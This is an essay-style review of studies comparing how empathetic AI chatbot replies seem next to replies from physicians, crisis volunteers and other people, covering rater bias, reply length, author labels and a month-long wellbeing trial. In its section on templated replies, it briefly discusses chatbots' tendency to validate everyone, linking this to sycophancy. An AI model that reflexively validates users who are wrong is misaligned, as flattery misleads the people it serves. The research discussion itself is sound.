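*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 randomly drawn exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each exchange included an October 2022 reply from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. That December, the researchers pasted each question into a new ChatGPT session, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

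Five of the study's authors, all licensed health professionals, acted as raters. Three of them judged each pair of replies, in random order and without knowing which one the chatbot had written. They chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the better reply | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Average quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Average empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
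| Replies rated empathetic (4 or more) | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

Ayers and colleagues report that empathetic replies were 9.8 times as common from ChatGPT as from physicians (88 replies against 9). This ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. If a reply needs only a 3 ("moderately empathetic") to count as empathetic, the shares are 85% and 20%, and the ratio falls to about four. The average scores, which don't depend on a cut-off, still differ by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a very large difference.

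In one of the paper's examples, someone who had splashed bleach in an eye asked about the risk of going blind. The physician wrote that it would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need urgent care and repeated that blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, compared with 2.33 for the physician's.

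In another case, about a head injury, the physician's list of danger signs scored slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's reply (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three raters preferred ChatGPT's. Evidently, people can prefer a reply for its warmth or length even when they think the other one has better information.

### What the forum comparison leaves open

The physicians were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, with no medical records and no particular reason to be comforting. A quarter of their replies were 17 words or fewer. The study therefore compares ChatGPT with how doctors write on Reddit, which may be very different from how they write to their own patients.

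ChatGPT's replies were also four times as long as the physicians'. To check whether this mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% (95% interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was among the longest quarter. ChatGPT's lead shrank as physicians wrote more, but it didn't disappear. However, the check didn't compare replies of equal length. The longest quarter starts at just 62 words, so many of those replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

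The raters were physicians who had co-written the study and had an interest in its result, although they didn't know who had written each reply. They also hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they didn't feel the fear of a patient who might go blind after a bleach accident. Nobody followed up with the patients to see whether either kind of reply helped them.

### The same replies under different labels

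Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the 195 questions to separate the effect of the text from the effect of its label. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagining that they were the patient. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply came from ChatGPT or a physician, and, separately, which of the two they named as its author. These are the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

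| Who really wrote the reply | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the text from a physician's to ChatGPT's raised the rating by about 1 point, roughly three times as much as changing the label from "chatbot" to "physician" (about 0.3 points).

The most relevant comparison in practice is between truthfully labeled replies, which scored 3.30 for ChatGPT and 2.58 for physicians. ChatGPT's lead of 0.72 is about two thirds of its lead when both replies carried a physician's name. Its lead in trust shrank by a larger proportion, from 0.82 points when both replies had the same label to 0.46 points when the labels were truthful.

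In this experiment, ChatGPT therefore keeps a smaller advantage in empathy when readers are told that it wrote the reply. The highest-rated combination in the table is AI text that readers believe a doctor wrote, so a hospital that used AI to write messages would get better ratings by hiding it. Ruben and colleagues still consider disclosure an ethical imperative.

The main weakness is the number of exclusions. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and dropped about 1,000 who failed an attention check, couldn't summarise the question or misremembered the stated author. That left 978 people who saw the "physician" label and only 476 who saw the "chatbot" label. As in Festor's experiment, the exclusions cast more doubt on the label's effect than on the difference between the texts, because within each label nearly equal numbers of people read each text.

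Eleven research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study also coded the replies for 13 features, on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. ChatGPT scored much higher on referring back to the patient's own details (2.41 against 1.56), using collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and encouraging follow-up (2.71 against 1.61). It also scored higher on validating the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and offering reassurance (1.75 against 1.46), but these gaps were smaller.

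Much of what readers call empathy here may just be the impression that someone took their time. Reply length is therefore a problem for these comparisons, since a 17-word reply will almost always look hurried. This also suggests that doctors could close much of the gap with ten more minutes for each message, but few have that time. Research on emotional support has found that AI replies tend to repeat the same structure.

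### Fifteen studies and an average

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared the empathy of LLMs and health professionals in replies to real patients' questions. In 13 of them, at least one AI model scored significantly higher than the professionals. The researchers could pool 13 studies, all of which used ChatGPT, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in its favour (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20).

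To make such a figure easier to picture, one can convert it into the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. If ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, then

chance = Φ(standardised mean difference / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Here 0.87 / √2 is 0.62, and 73% of the curve lies below that. ChatGPT would therefore get the higher rating about three times in four.

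That average hides enormous differences between studies. I² was 97%, and the individual estimates ran from about one SD in favour of humans to two SD in favour of AI:

| Subject of the questions | Human comparator | Model | AI's lead, in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| General health, on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
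| Autism | Physicians on a consultation website | GPT-4 | 0.80 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | The clinic's own staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatology | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Ayers's result is the second largest of the 13 and more than twice the average. Howcroft and colleagues note that professionals replied to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the 15 studies. AI did moderately better in the internal medicine study, and the dermatologists did clearly better in the dermatology study. These two studies come closest to ordinary medical practice and their results are divided, whereas the evidence from public forums heavily favours AI. Two studies are too few to settle the question, especially as the dermatology study was small and used the older model.

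In the other exception, also a dermatology study, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts. Clinicians used more of them overall than Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, although the model expressed compassion more often. Nobody had instructed the model to be empathetic. There is no obvious reason why dermatologists would do so well, and with only two studies, both may simply have happened to involve weaker models and more attentive doctors.

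Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine of the 15 studies and serious in the other six. Reddit was a common source of questions, and its users may be people who have trouble getting care elsewhere. All the empathy ratings came from observers. Fourteen of the studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question such as "How empathetic is this reply?" The exception was the multiple sclerosis study, which used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, ten questions on qualities such as listening and understanding. It found the smallest advantage of any study that favoured AI, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Answers to a single question may reflect a general liking for longer, more polished replies, which ten specific questions would partly filter out. But the multiple sclerosis study also differed in other ways, and it used only four patient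 emails.

A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), reports an even larger average of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). It adds less evidence than its date suggests, because its search ended in March 2025, six of its ten studies were already in the earlier review, and the average comes from only four studies.

The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reconcile with those four studies. Howcroft and colleagues estimated leads of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 SD for three of them, and in the fourth the difference was close to zero. Weighting these roughly equally gives about 0.6. Richter and colleagues had to fill in some missing figures on the spread of ratings, which may explain the discrepancy. They also report Ayers's 9.8 as an odds ratio, but it is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio would be about 17.

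The fourth study in the review compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease, in 1,578 evaluations. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the physicians. In a subset taken from longer exchanges between patients and doctors, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic and worse overall. Answering one question kindly may be easier for a model than following someone's worries through a conversation. However, the study used GPT-3.5, and later models are far better at holding a conversation.

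### Different models and different doctors

For *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 239 questions about autism from DXY, a Chinese medical consultation website. In August 2023, they had GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answer the questions. Three senior physicians rated the replies without knowing who had written them.

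| Measure | Physicians | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average empathy | 3.13 | 3.64 | 3.11 |
| Average usefulness | 3.54 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Chosen as the best reply | 46.9% | 34.9% | 18.3% |

ChatGPT was significantly more empathetic than the physicians, but ERNIE Bot was not. So whether "AI" was more empathetic than doctors in this study depended on the chatbot. The researchers had expected ERNIE Bot to have an advantage because its training data included more Chinese text.

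Raters also preferred the physicians' replies most often because they found them more useful and relevant, even though ChatGPT's were more empathetic. The two chatbots together received 53% of choices, so they may have split some of the vote. Perceived empathy and overall preference don't always go together, though they did in Ayers's study.

The results depend as much on which physicians are compared with the chatbot as on the chatbot itself. On DXY, where patients pay for consultations, 43.5% of the ratings of physicians were 4 or higher for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the replies from the volunteer physicians in Ayers's study. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of individual ratings, the second is a share of averages of three ratings, and the raters came from different countries. Still, the gap between these two groups of doctors is larger than the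 gap between ChatGPT and the doctors in He's study.

The choice of model still matters among newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors judged replies to health questions on Reddit in ten areas. They agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were empathetic in more than 90% of ratings. GPT-5's replies had a lower rate of agreement and significantly more disagreement. Both models did much better than the physicians. But the physicians' replies again came from Reddit, so the study mainly shows that better models still outperform the same weak comparison group.

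AI may have less of an advantage over physicians who write with more care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), health professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life decisions in intensive care. They gave an empathy score of at least 4 to 43% of the physicians' explanations, 42% of the AI's, and 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised. The study covered a single hospital, with invented scenarios and 30 professional raters. If the result holds up, combining physicians and AI matters more than which of them writes better alone, because the combination scored far higher than either.

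### When patients do the rating

Several studies have used patients instead of clinicians as raters, and chatbots have mostly kept their advantage. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered 100 questions from a German website where specialists advise the public. The researchers asked it to write as a physician would and removed phrases that revealed it was a chatbot. According to Richter and colleagues, 64 patients rated its replies 4.18 for empathy, compared with 2.70 for the specialists' replies.

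In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated answers to 200 questions about weight-loss surgery. The LLM averaged 4.1 for empathy and the physicians 3.2. Patients also rated length on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. The LLM averaged 3.4 and the physicians 2.4, so patients found the LLM's answers slightly too long and the physicians' somewhat too short. Physicians wrote longer and more empathetic answers to the harder questions, which suggests that some of their brevity elsewhere was a choice.

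Patients and professionals don't always agree, however. In a study of lupus that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, rheumatologists reading in Chinese found GPT-4 more empathetic than human specialists, but patients found no significant difference. In English it was the other way around.

These patients rated answers as readers, but asking people about a conversation they needed themselves would be more informative. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, did this with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent appointment, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, while a physician watched for safety problems. Most patients rated AMIE favourably on nearly every measure. In interviews, they often called it empathetic.

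But the physicians who later read the transcripts tended to rate the same conversations more highly than the patients had. If that is generally true, studies with clinicians as raters overstate how well a chatbot comes across to its user. Brodeur's study can't show whether patients would have preferred a human, because it had no group that talked with a physician in the same way. The chatbots' advantage therefore holds when patients rate replies to other people's messages, but it hasn't been tested with patients rating replies to their own.

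### Replies of equal length

There is less evidence on the effect of length. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT wrote both full and brief replies. The full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of the surgical staff, but the brief ones did not (P = .125). This doesn't show that brief AI replies are only as empathetic as human ones, because the study was so small that a real advantage could easily have gone undetected. But together with the shrinking lead in Ayers's data, the result suggests that length accounts for part of the chatbots' advantage.

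In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of answers to questions about medication, physicians did better overall than ChatGPT even though their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. The evaluators weren't told who had written each answer, but when asked, they identified ChatGPT's in 98.6% to 100% of cases. If raters can recognise AI text this easily, blinding may have failed in other studies too, and raters' opinions about AI could have raised or lowered their ratings.

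On present evidence, chatbots keep their advantage over physicians when the physicians write somewhat longer replies, but it's unclear how much of it would remain at equal length. An experiment in which physicians and a current model wrote to the same word limit would settle much of this.

Comparing replies of equal length matters for deciding whether AI is more skilled than physicians. It matters less for predicting which reply a patient will like, because a doctor with forty messages to answer will write short replies. The same distinction applies to slowing AI down to human speed in the persuasion studies.

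### A live video consultation

Writing suits chatbots, and most doctors are more used to talking. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE that held spoken consultations over video. It ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one component talking to the patient while others planned the consultation and watched for visible symptoms. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios, acting out each one once with AMIE and once with one of ten physicians. Twenty other physicians then judged the recordings.

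The consultations took about the same time, 8.9 minutes with AMIE and 9.3 with the human physicians, so this design removes much of the difference in length that complicates the written studies. The physicians who watched the recordings gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the human physicians 71%, and they also rated AMIE higher for building a relationship. The actors who took part in the consultations saw no significant difference in empathy. They rated the human physicians higher for rapport and partnership, but not significantly.

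As in the Boston clinic, the observers judged the AI more favorably than the people who had talked with it did. Whether the advantage holds in speech therefore depends on whose judgment we trust. I would give more weight to the actors, since rapport forms between the people in a conversation, but they were playing a part and had no real illness to worry about.

The setting put both sides at a disadvantage. AMIE had no face, so the researchers asked the physicians to turn off their cameras too, which meant they couldn't use eye contact or facial expression. AMIE's voice was recognisably synthetic, so the actors probably knew when they were talking to an AI. If an AI label lowers ratings of speech as it lowered ratings of ChatGPT's written replies in Ruben's experiment, the actors would have rated AMIE lower for this reason.

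AMIE was also poor at noticing feelings. In automated tests, it scored 29% on recognising a patient's emotional state and judging whether it matched what the patient was saying. It could evidently sound empathetic without being good at reading a face or a voice. This weakness might matter little for a sprained wrist, but it could be serious when a patient looks upset and says that everything is fine.

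Patients may also say different things when they know they are talking to an AI. Nagda and colleagues cite a study by Reis and others in which people who believed they were writing to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than people who believed they were writing to a physician. Disclosure could therefore affect care as well as ratings, because good care depends on what patients report.

### Trials and everyday use

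Howcroft and colleagues found one randomised trial, in which Chinese researchers assigned patients at a hospital's outpatient reception to nurses working alone or to nurses working with a system based on GPT-3.5. Raters reading transcripts of the 2,164 live conversations rated the AI-assisted ones 0.79 SD more empathetic. This is better evidence than a forum comparison because it used real patients and random assignment. But the trial tested nurse-supervised AI at a reception desk, and again the raters weren't the patients.

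When clinics have given doctors AI drafts for their messages, the results have been modest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes a pilot in which GPT-4 drafted 9,621 replies for 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists. On average they used 20% of the drafts. They spent as long as before reading and answering messages, but reported less workload and exhaustion. Some complained about the drafts' tone, which is surprising given how well the technology scores on empathy. A phrase that comforts a stranger on Reddit may sound false when a doctor sends it to a patient she has treated for years.

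Direct evidence of benefit to patients is scarce. In one study reviewed by Richter and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, and the time doctors needed to explain the reports fell from 35 minutes to 10. Better comprehension matters to patients, but the study compared GPT-4's version with the standard report, not with a plain-language version written by a human. None of the ten studies in the review followed patients over time, so they can't show whether more empathetic text improves health or whether patients continue to trust it.

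Empathetic care from human clinicians appears to help patients, since earlier reviews have linked it to less pain and anxiety. Some of this benefit plausibly comes from the words themselves and would carry over to a chatbot. But some may come from believing that another person understands and will take responsibility for what happens next.

In Armbruster's study, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful, but patients couldn't tell which ones and rated them highly. Patients' ratings therefore can't be used to check whether medical advice is safe, whoever wrote it. The human specialists gave more potentially harmful answers than ChatGPT did, and their answers were less often correct, so these results are not a reason to prefer the specialists.

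## Emotional support: why AI replies are rated more empathetic

People who write to a doctor usually need information more than warmth, but when they tell someone about a breakup or a miserable week at work, warmth may be all they need. Researchers have also compared AI with people in these personal exchanges, and the human writers in those studies had more reason to be kind than the volunteer physicians on Reddit.

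### Crisis responders and psychology graduates

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four preregistered experiments with 556 participants. They wrote short accounts of ten personal experiences, five good and five bad. Participants read an account with one reply from a human and one from GPT-4, rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better reply.

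In the first two experiments, ten Prolific members wrote the human replies, and the researchers kept those from the five whom a panel most often ranked as compassionate. In the other two, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

| Experiment | Human writers | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected Prolific members | 0.58 | – |
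| 2 | Selected Prolific members | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | – | 0.50 |

AI replies were rated higher in every comparison, and by a wider margin when the account described a bad experience. In the third experiment, participants preferred the AI's reply to the crisis responder's 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written each reply, and 62% when they did.

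The comparison with experts is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It included only five crisis responders, volunteers trained to talk with distressed callers by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear how someone is doing. In the study, they wrote single messages to invented strangers, and raters found the selected Prolific members no less compassionate. What the responders had learned on the crisis line gave them no apparent advantage in this task.

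Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, used 101 real Reddit posts asking for support. They hired 27 writers with degrees in psychology or a related field, who charged $18 to $30 an hour and spent roughly ten minutes on each reply. Another 500 people rated the replies without knowing who had written them.

| Writer | Average empathy (1–5) | Average words |
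|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 3.71 | 234 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.14 | 147 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 166 |

The studies of physicians left open whether length explained AI's lead. It can't explain the lead here, because the humans wrote as much as GPT-4 Turbo and far more than the other two models. The lead here is also only about a third of ChatGPT's 1.5-point lead over the Reddit physicians. The raters and questions were different, but this again suggests that much of ChatGPT's lead came from a weak comparison group.

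The researchers asked the humans to write as a close friend would and the models to write as a peer supporter, and a friend's tone can seem odd to an outsider. Some of the human writers may also have used AI, which would probably have made the gap look smaller than it is.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, also concludes that readers find AI's language more empathetic than people's. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 comparisons that Ong's group pooled favoured AI, with an average effect size (g) of 0.54. At that size, a random AI reply would outscore a random human one about 65% of the time.

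### How the models build a reply

To find out what readers were responding to, Gueorguieva and colleagues broke the replies into ten "tactics". Three coders marked each phrase with at most one of them:

- **Emotional expression:** the writer's own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
- **Paraphrasing:** restating what the person said.
- **Validation:** telling them that their feelings are normal or justified.
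- **Empowerment:** praising their character or ability to cope.
- **Reappraisal:** offering another way to see the situation.
- **Advice** and **information**.
- **Self-disclosure:** describing a similar experience of one's own.
- **Assistance:** offering to do something for them.
- **Questioning:** asking to hear more.

When a reply used the same tactic several times in a row, such as giving several pieces of advice, the coders counted it once. Each reply then became a string of letters, one for each tactic in order. An invented example is: "I'm so sorry. It sounds as if the new job has swallowed your evenings, and anyone would be worn out. You could ask for fixed hours. Many employers allow it." This reply contains an emotional expression (X), paraphrasing (P), validation (V), advice (A) and information (I), so its string is XPVAI.

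The researchers then searched for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible while covering as much of each one as possible. They arrived at this sequence:

1. An emotional expression, which is optional.
2. Paraphrasing, validation or both, in any order.
3. Another emotional expression or some empowerment, also optional.
4. Advice, information and more paraphrasing, in any order.
5. Validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal, in any order.
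6. Step 4 again, then step 5, then step 4 a last time.

A short reply also fits the pattern if it follows the sequence and ends after step 4 or later. The invented reply about the new job does this, so the pattern covers all of it. If the reply had ended with a question, the shorter version would not have fitted.

In a second study, the researchers tested for the same pattern on 1,000 other Reddit posts, using newer models and an LLM to do the coding. The human replies were the most popular comments of at least 100 words.

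| Writer | Replies that fit the pattern | Share of tactics covered in those replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters (second study) | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (second study) | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (second study) | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B (second study) | 60% | 81% |

The second study is the fairer test of the pattern, because the researchers had fitted it to the replies in the first study. In the second, the models still followed the pattern in 60% to 83% of replies, even though they came from three different companies.

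The pattern is looser than the word "template" implies, since it allows seven of the ten tactics, mostly in flexible order. It excludes self-disclosure, offers of help and questions, so an early "the same thing happened to me" breaks the match. About 68% of the Reddit commenters talked about their own experience, compared with 17% of the psychology graduates and none of the models in the first study. Self-disclosure probably explains much of the difference between 6% and 40%.

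On average, a human reply used about as many different tactics as an AI reply, with 5.5 for the graduates and between 5.1 and 5.5 for the models. But the human replies differed more from one another. One person might tell a story and another might ask three questions, while the models nearly always paraphrased and usually validated soon afterwards.

### Does a formula count as skill?

The models presumably learned the sequence from people, since 40% of the psychology graduates' replies followed it too. Counsellors also learn formulas, such as paraphrasing and asking questions as part of active listening, and nobody thinks less of them for it. If a formula reliably makes a stranger feel understood, using it well seems like a skill, and AI might help people acquire it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which volunteer supporters wrote more empathetic messages when an AI suggested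 edits.

But a skilled supporter also knows when to depart from the formula. Someone who has just lost a parent may not want six suggestions, and someone who has treated a friend badly may not need to hear that their feelings are valid. A model that validates everyone will validate people who are wrong, which is one reason Gueorguieva and colleagues link the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Raters would hardly notice this problem, because each saw only four to eight replies, all to different posts.

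It also isn't certain that the formula explains the high ratings. The researchers suggest that it does, but they designed the study to describe the replies, not to find out which ones work best. A direct test would compare two versions by the same writer, one that follows the sequence and one that doesn't.

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the predictable rhythm only after several conversations. That seems likely, because being told "it makes complete sense that you feel this way" can be a relief at first, but after many conversations users know the sentence is coming whatever they type. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might adapt to what a user likes, which these one-off replies couldn't show.

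### The same words under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. They ran nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote the replies but some participants believed a person had written them. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote back, and then rated the reply.

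In Rubin et al. (2025), people who thought a human had written an AI reply rated it 0.34 SD more empathetic than people who thought an AI had written it. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the procedure with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47 SD. The average ratings were 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label. A rating of 8.5 is still high, and does not fit the claim in Springer Nature's press release, which Scimex published as *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, that people tend to reject emotional support from a chatbot.

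The size of the penalty depends on the kind of empathy. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (affective empathy), and caring enough to want to help (motivational empathy). Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each emphasised one of the three. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that the label made almost no difference to replies that showed understanding. Replies that expressed shared feeling or care scored higher when participants thought a human had written them.

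Participants who suspected that their human partner had used AI also felt less empathy and support. The researchers didn't randomly assign that suspicion, so some people may have disliked a reply first and then suspected AI.

In their experiments with relationship advice, Festor and colleagues varied the real author as well as the label, and had readers rate all three kinds of empathy. Their second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page, because so many participants in the first had misremembered it. These are the differences on a five-point scale:

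| Rating | AI-written minus human-written | "Human" label minus "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding | 0.67 | Not significant (p = .04) |
| Motivation to help | 0.35 | Not significant (p = .012) |
| Shared feeling | Not significant | 0.33 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that the bias against AI labels is limited and that their results challenge earlier work, including Rubin's. But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, partly because they required p-values below .01. At the usual threshold of .05, the AI label would have significantly lowered all four ratings. Their participants also read advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's had just described their own experience and may have cared more about who was replying.

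The choice of texts also matters. Festor and colleagues took texts from a task in which GPT-4 and people were both told to sound human, and used the 50 from each that earlier readers had found most human. Ratings of ordinary chatbot advice might fall more when readers learn that an AI wrote it.

### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

Readers can judge from the words alone whether a writer understands a problem. If a reply restates the problem accurately and identifies the part that hurts, the writer, human or AI, has evidently understood it in some sense. AI does this thoroughly, so its replies score well.

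"My heart aches for you", by contrast, is a claim about the writer's feelings, which readers can't confirm from the words alone. They have to rely on what they know about the writer, and most believe that a person can feel such things and a chatbot can't. This would explain why an AI label mainly lowers ratings of shared feeling and care. It may also explain why the label has so little effect on political messages, since an argument for a tax is equally good whoever makes it.

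As in Ruben's experiment with medical replies, accurate labels shrink AI's lead. They removed about half of it in the comparison with crisis responders, and they remove all of it in other settings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people received replies to their own difficult situations. AI's replies made people feel more heard, but AI and humans did equally well when the labels were accurate.

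### Choosing a human anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether each reply would come from a human or an AI, then received a real reply from that source. Across four studies, they chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher.

In the fourth study, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate empathy, and chose a human or an AI for each. They received up to two replies, either from another Prolific member or from GPT-4o. They rated the AI's replies 0.26 points more empathetic than the human ones on a seven-point scale, and felt more heard by the same margin.

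Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The paradox is fairly mild, since a 58% preference for humans still leaves many people choosing AI, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose it most of the time. People also rated each source only in situations where they had chosen it. Someone might pick AI for a problem at work and a human for a divorce, and it's easier to write a satisfying reply about the work problem.

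The third study reused the human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues, including those from the crisis responders. AI's lead in empathy was only 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. AI's advantage evidently shrinks a lot when the human replies are better written.

Participants also thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. Replies that seemed effortful made people feel more cared for, and this link was generally stronger for human replies. A person who visibly makes an effort may therefore have an advantage that AI lacks, but most of the people in these studies didn't seem to put much effort into their replies.

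Rubin and colleagues found that many participants were willing to wait for a human reply when they could have had one from an AI immediately. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply.

### Wellbeing after a month of conversations

These ratings don't measure whether anybody's life improved. The best evidence on that comes from a UK AI Security Institute trial, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday with a version of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three models that outscored the psychology graduates.

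The researchers randomly assigned each participant to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. They also varied how much the model behaved like a friend, using a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

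| Outcome | Warm AI minus cold AI | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0–100) | 7.4 | 0.6 (not significant) |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Emotional health after a month, in SD units | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

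People liked the warm AI more and felt better understood by it, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional health, as measured by a combination of standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% interval was −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so any effect is probably very small. Loneliness and social connection didn't change significantly either.

People who talked about their feelings for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 others who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. The emotional group was no better or worse off than these people, while the political group was slightly better off. The emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful instead of doing direct harm. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation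 or a month of them, so this comparison is less reliable.

The trial also tested the effects of talking to the same AI repeatedly. People found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Warm AI also slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, and that effect faded over the weeks too. People may have tired of formulaic replies, or the novelty may have worn off.

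Attachment grew over the same period. Each week, participants reported more sadness when their conversations ended, even as they felt less understood. About 23% became more attached to the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependency. By contrast, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra and Hernandez, 2025) reported large increases in perceived AI empathy as well as attachment among people who used AI actively.

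The trial has two important limits. First, its participants were a cross-section of adults who talked on a schedule, and most probably weren't in distress, so they had less to gain than someone who turns to a chatbot when upset. Second, no group talked with a human instead, and a month of short chats with a kind stranger might not have improved wellbeing either.

Chatbots designed for a specific problem have done better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about their breakup with people who only answered questionnaires. The researchers reported a sustained reduction in distress. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Both chatbots were built to change how people think or behave, which may matter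 more than how warm they sound.

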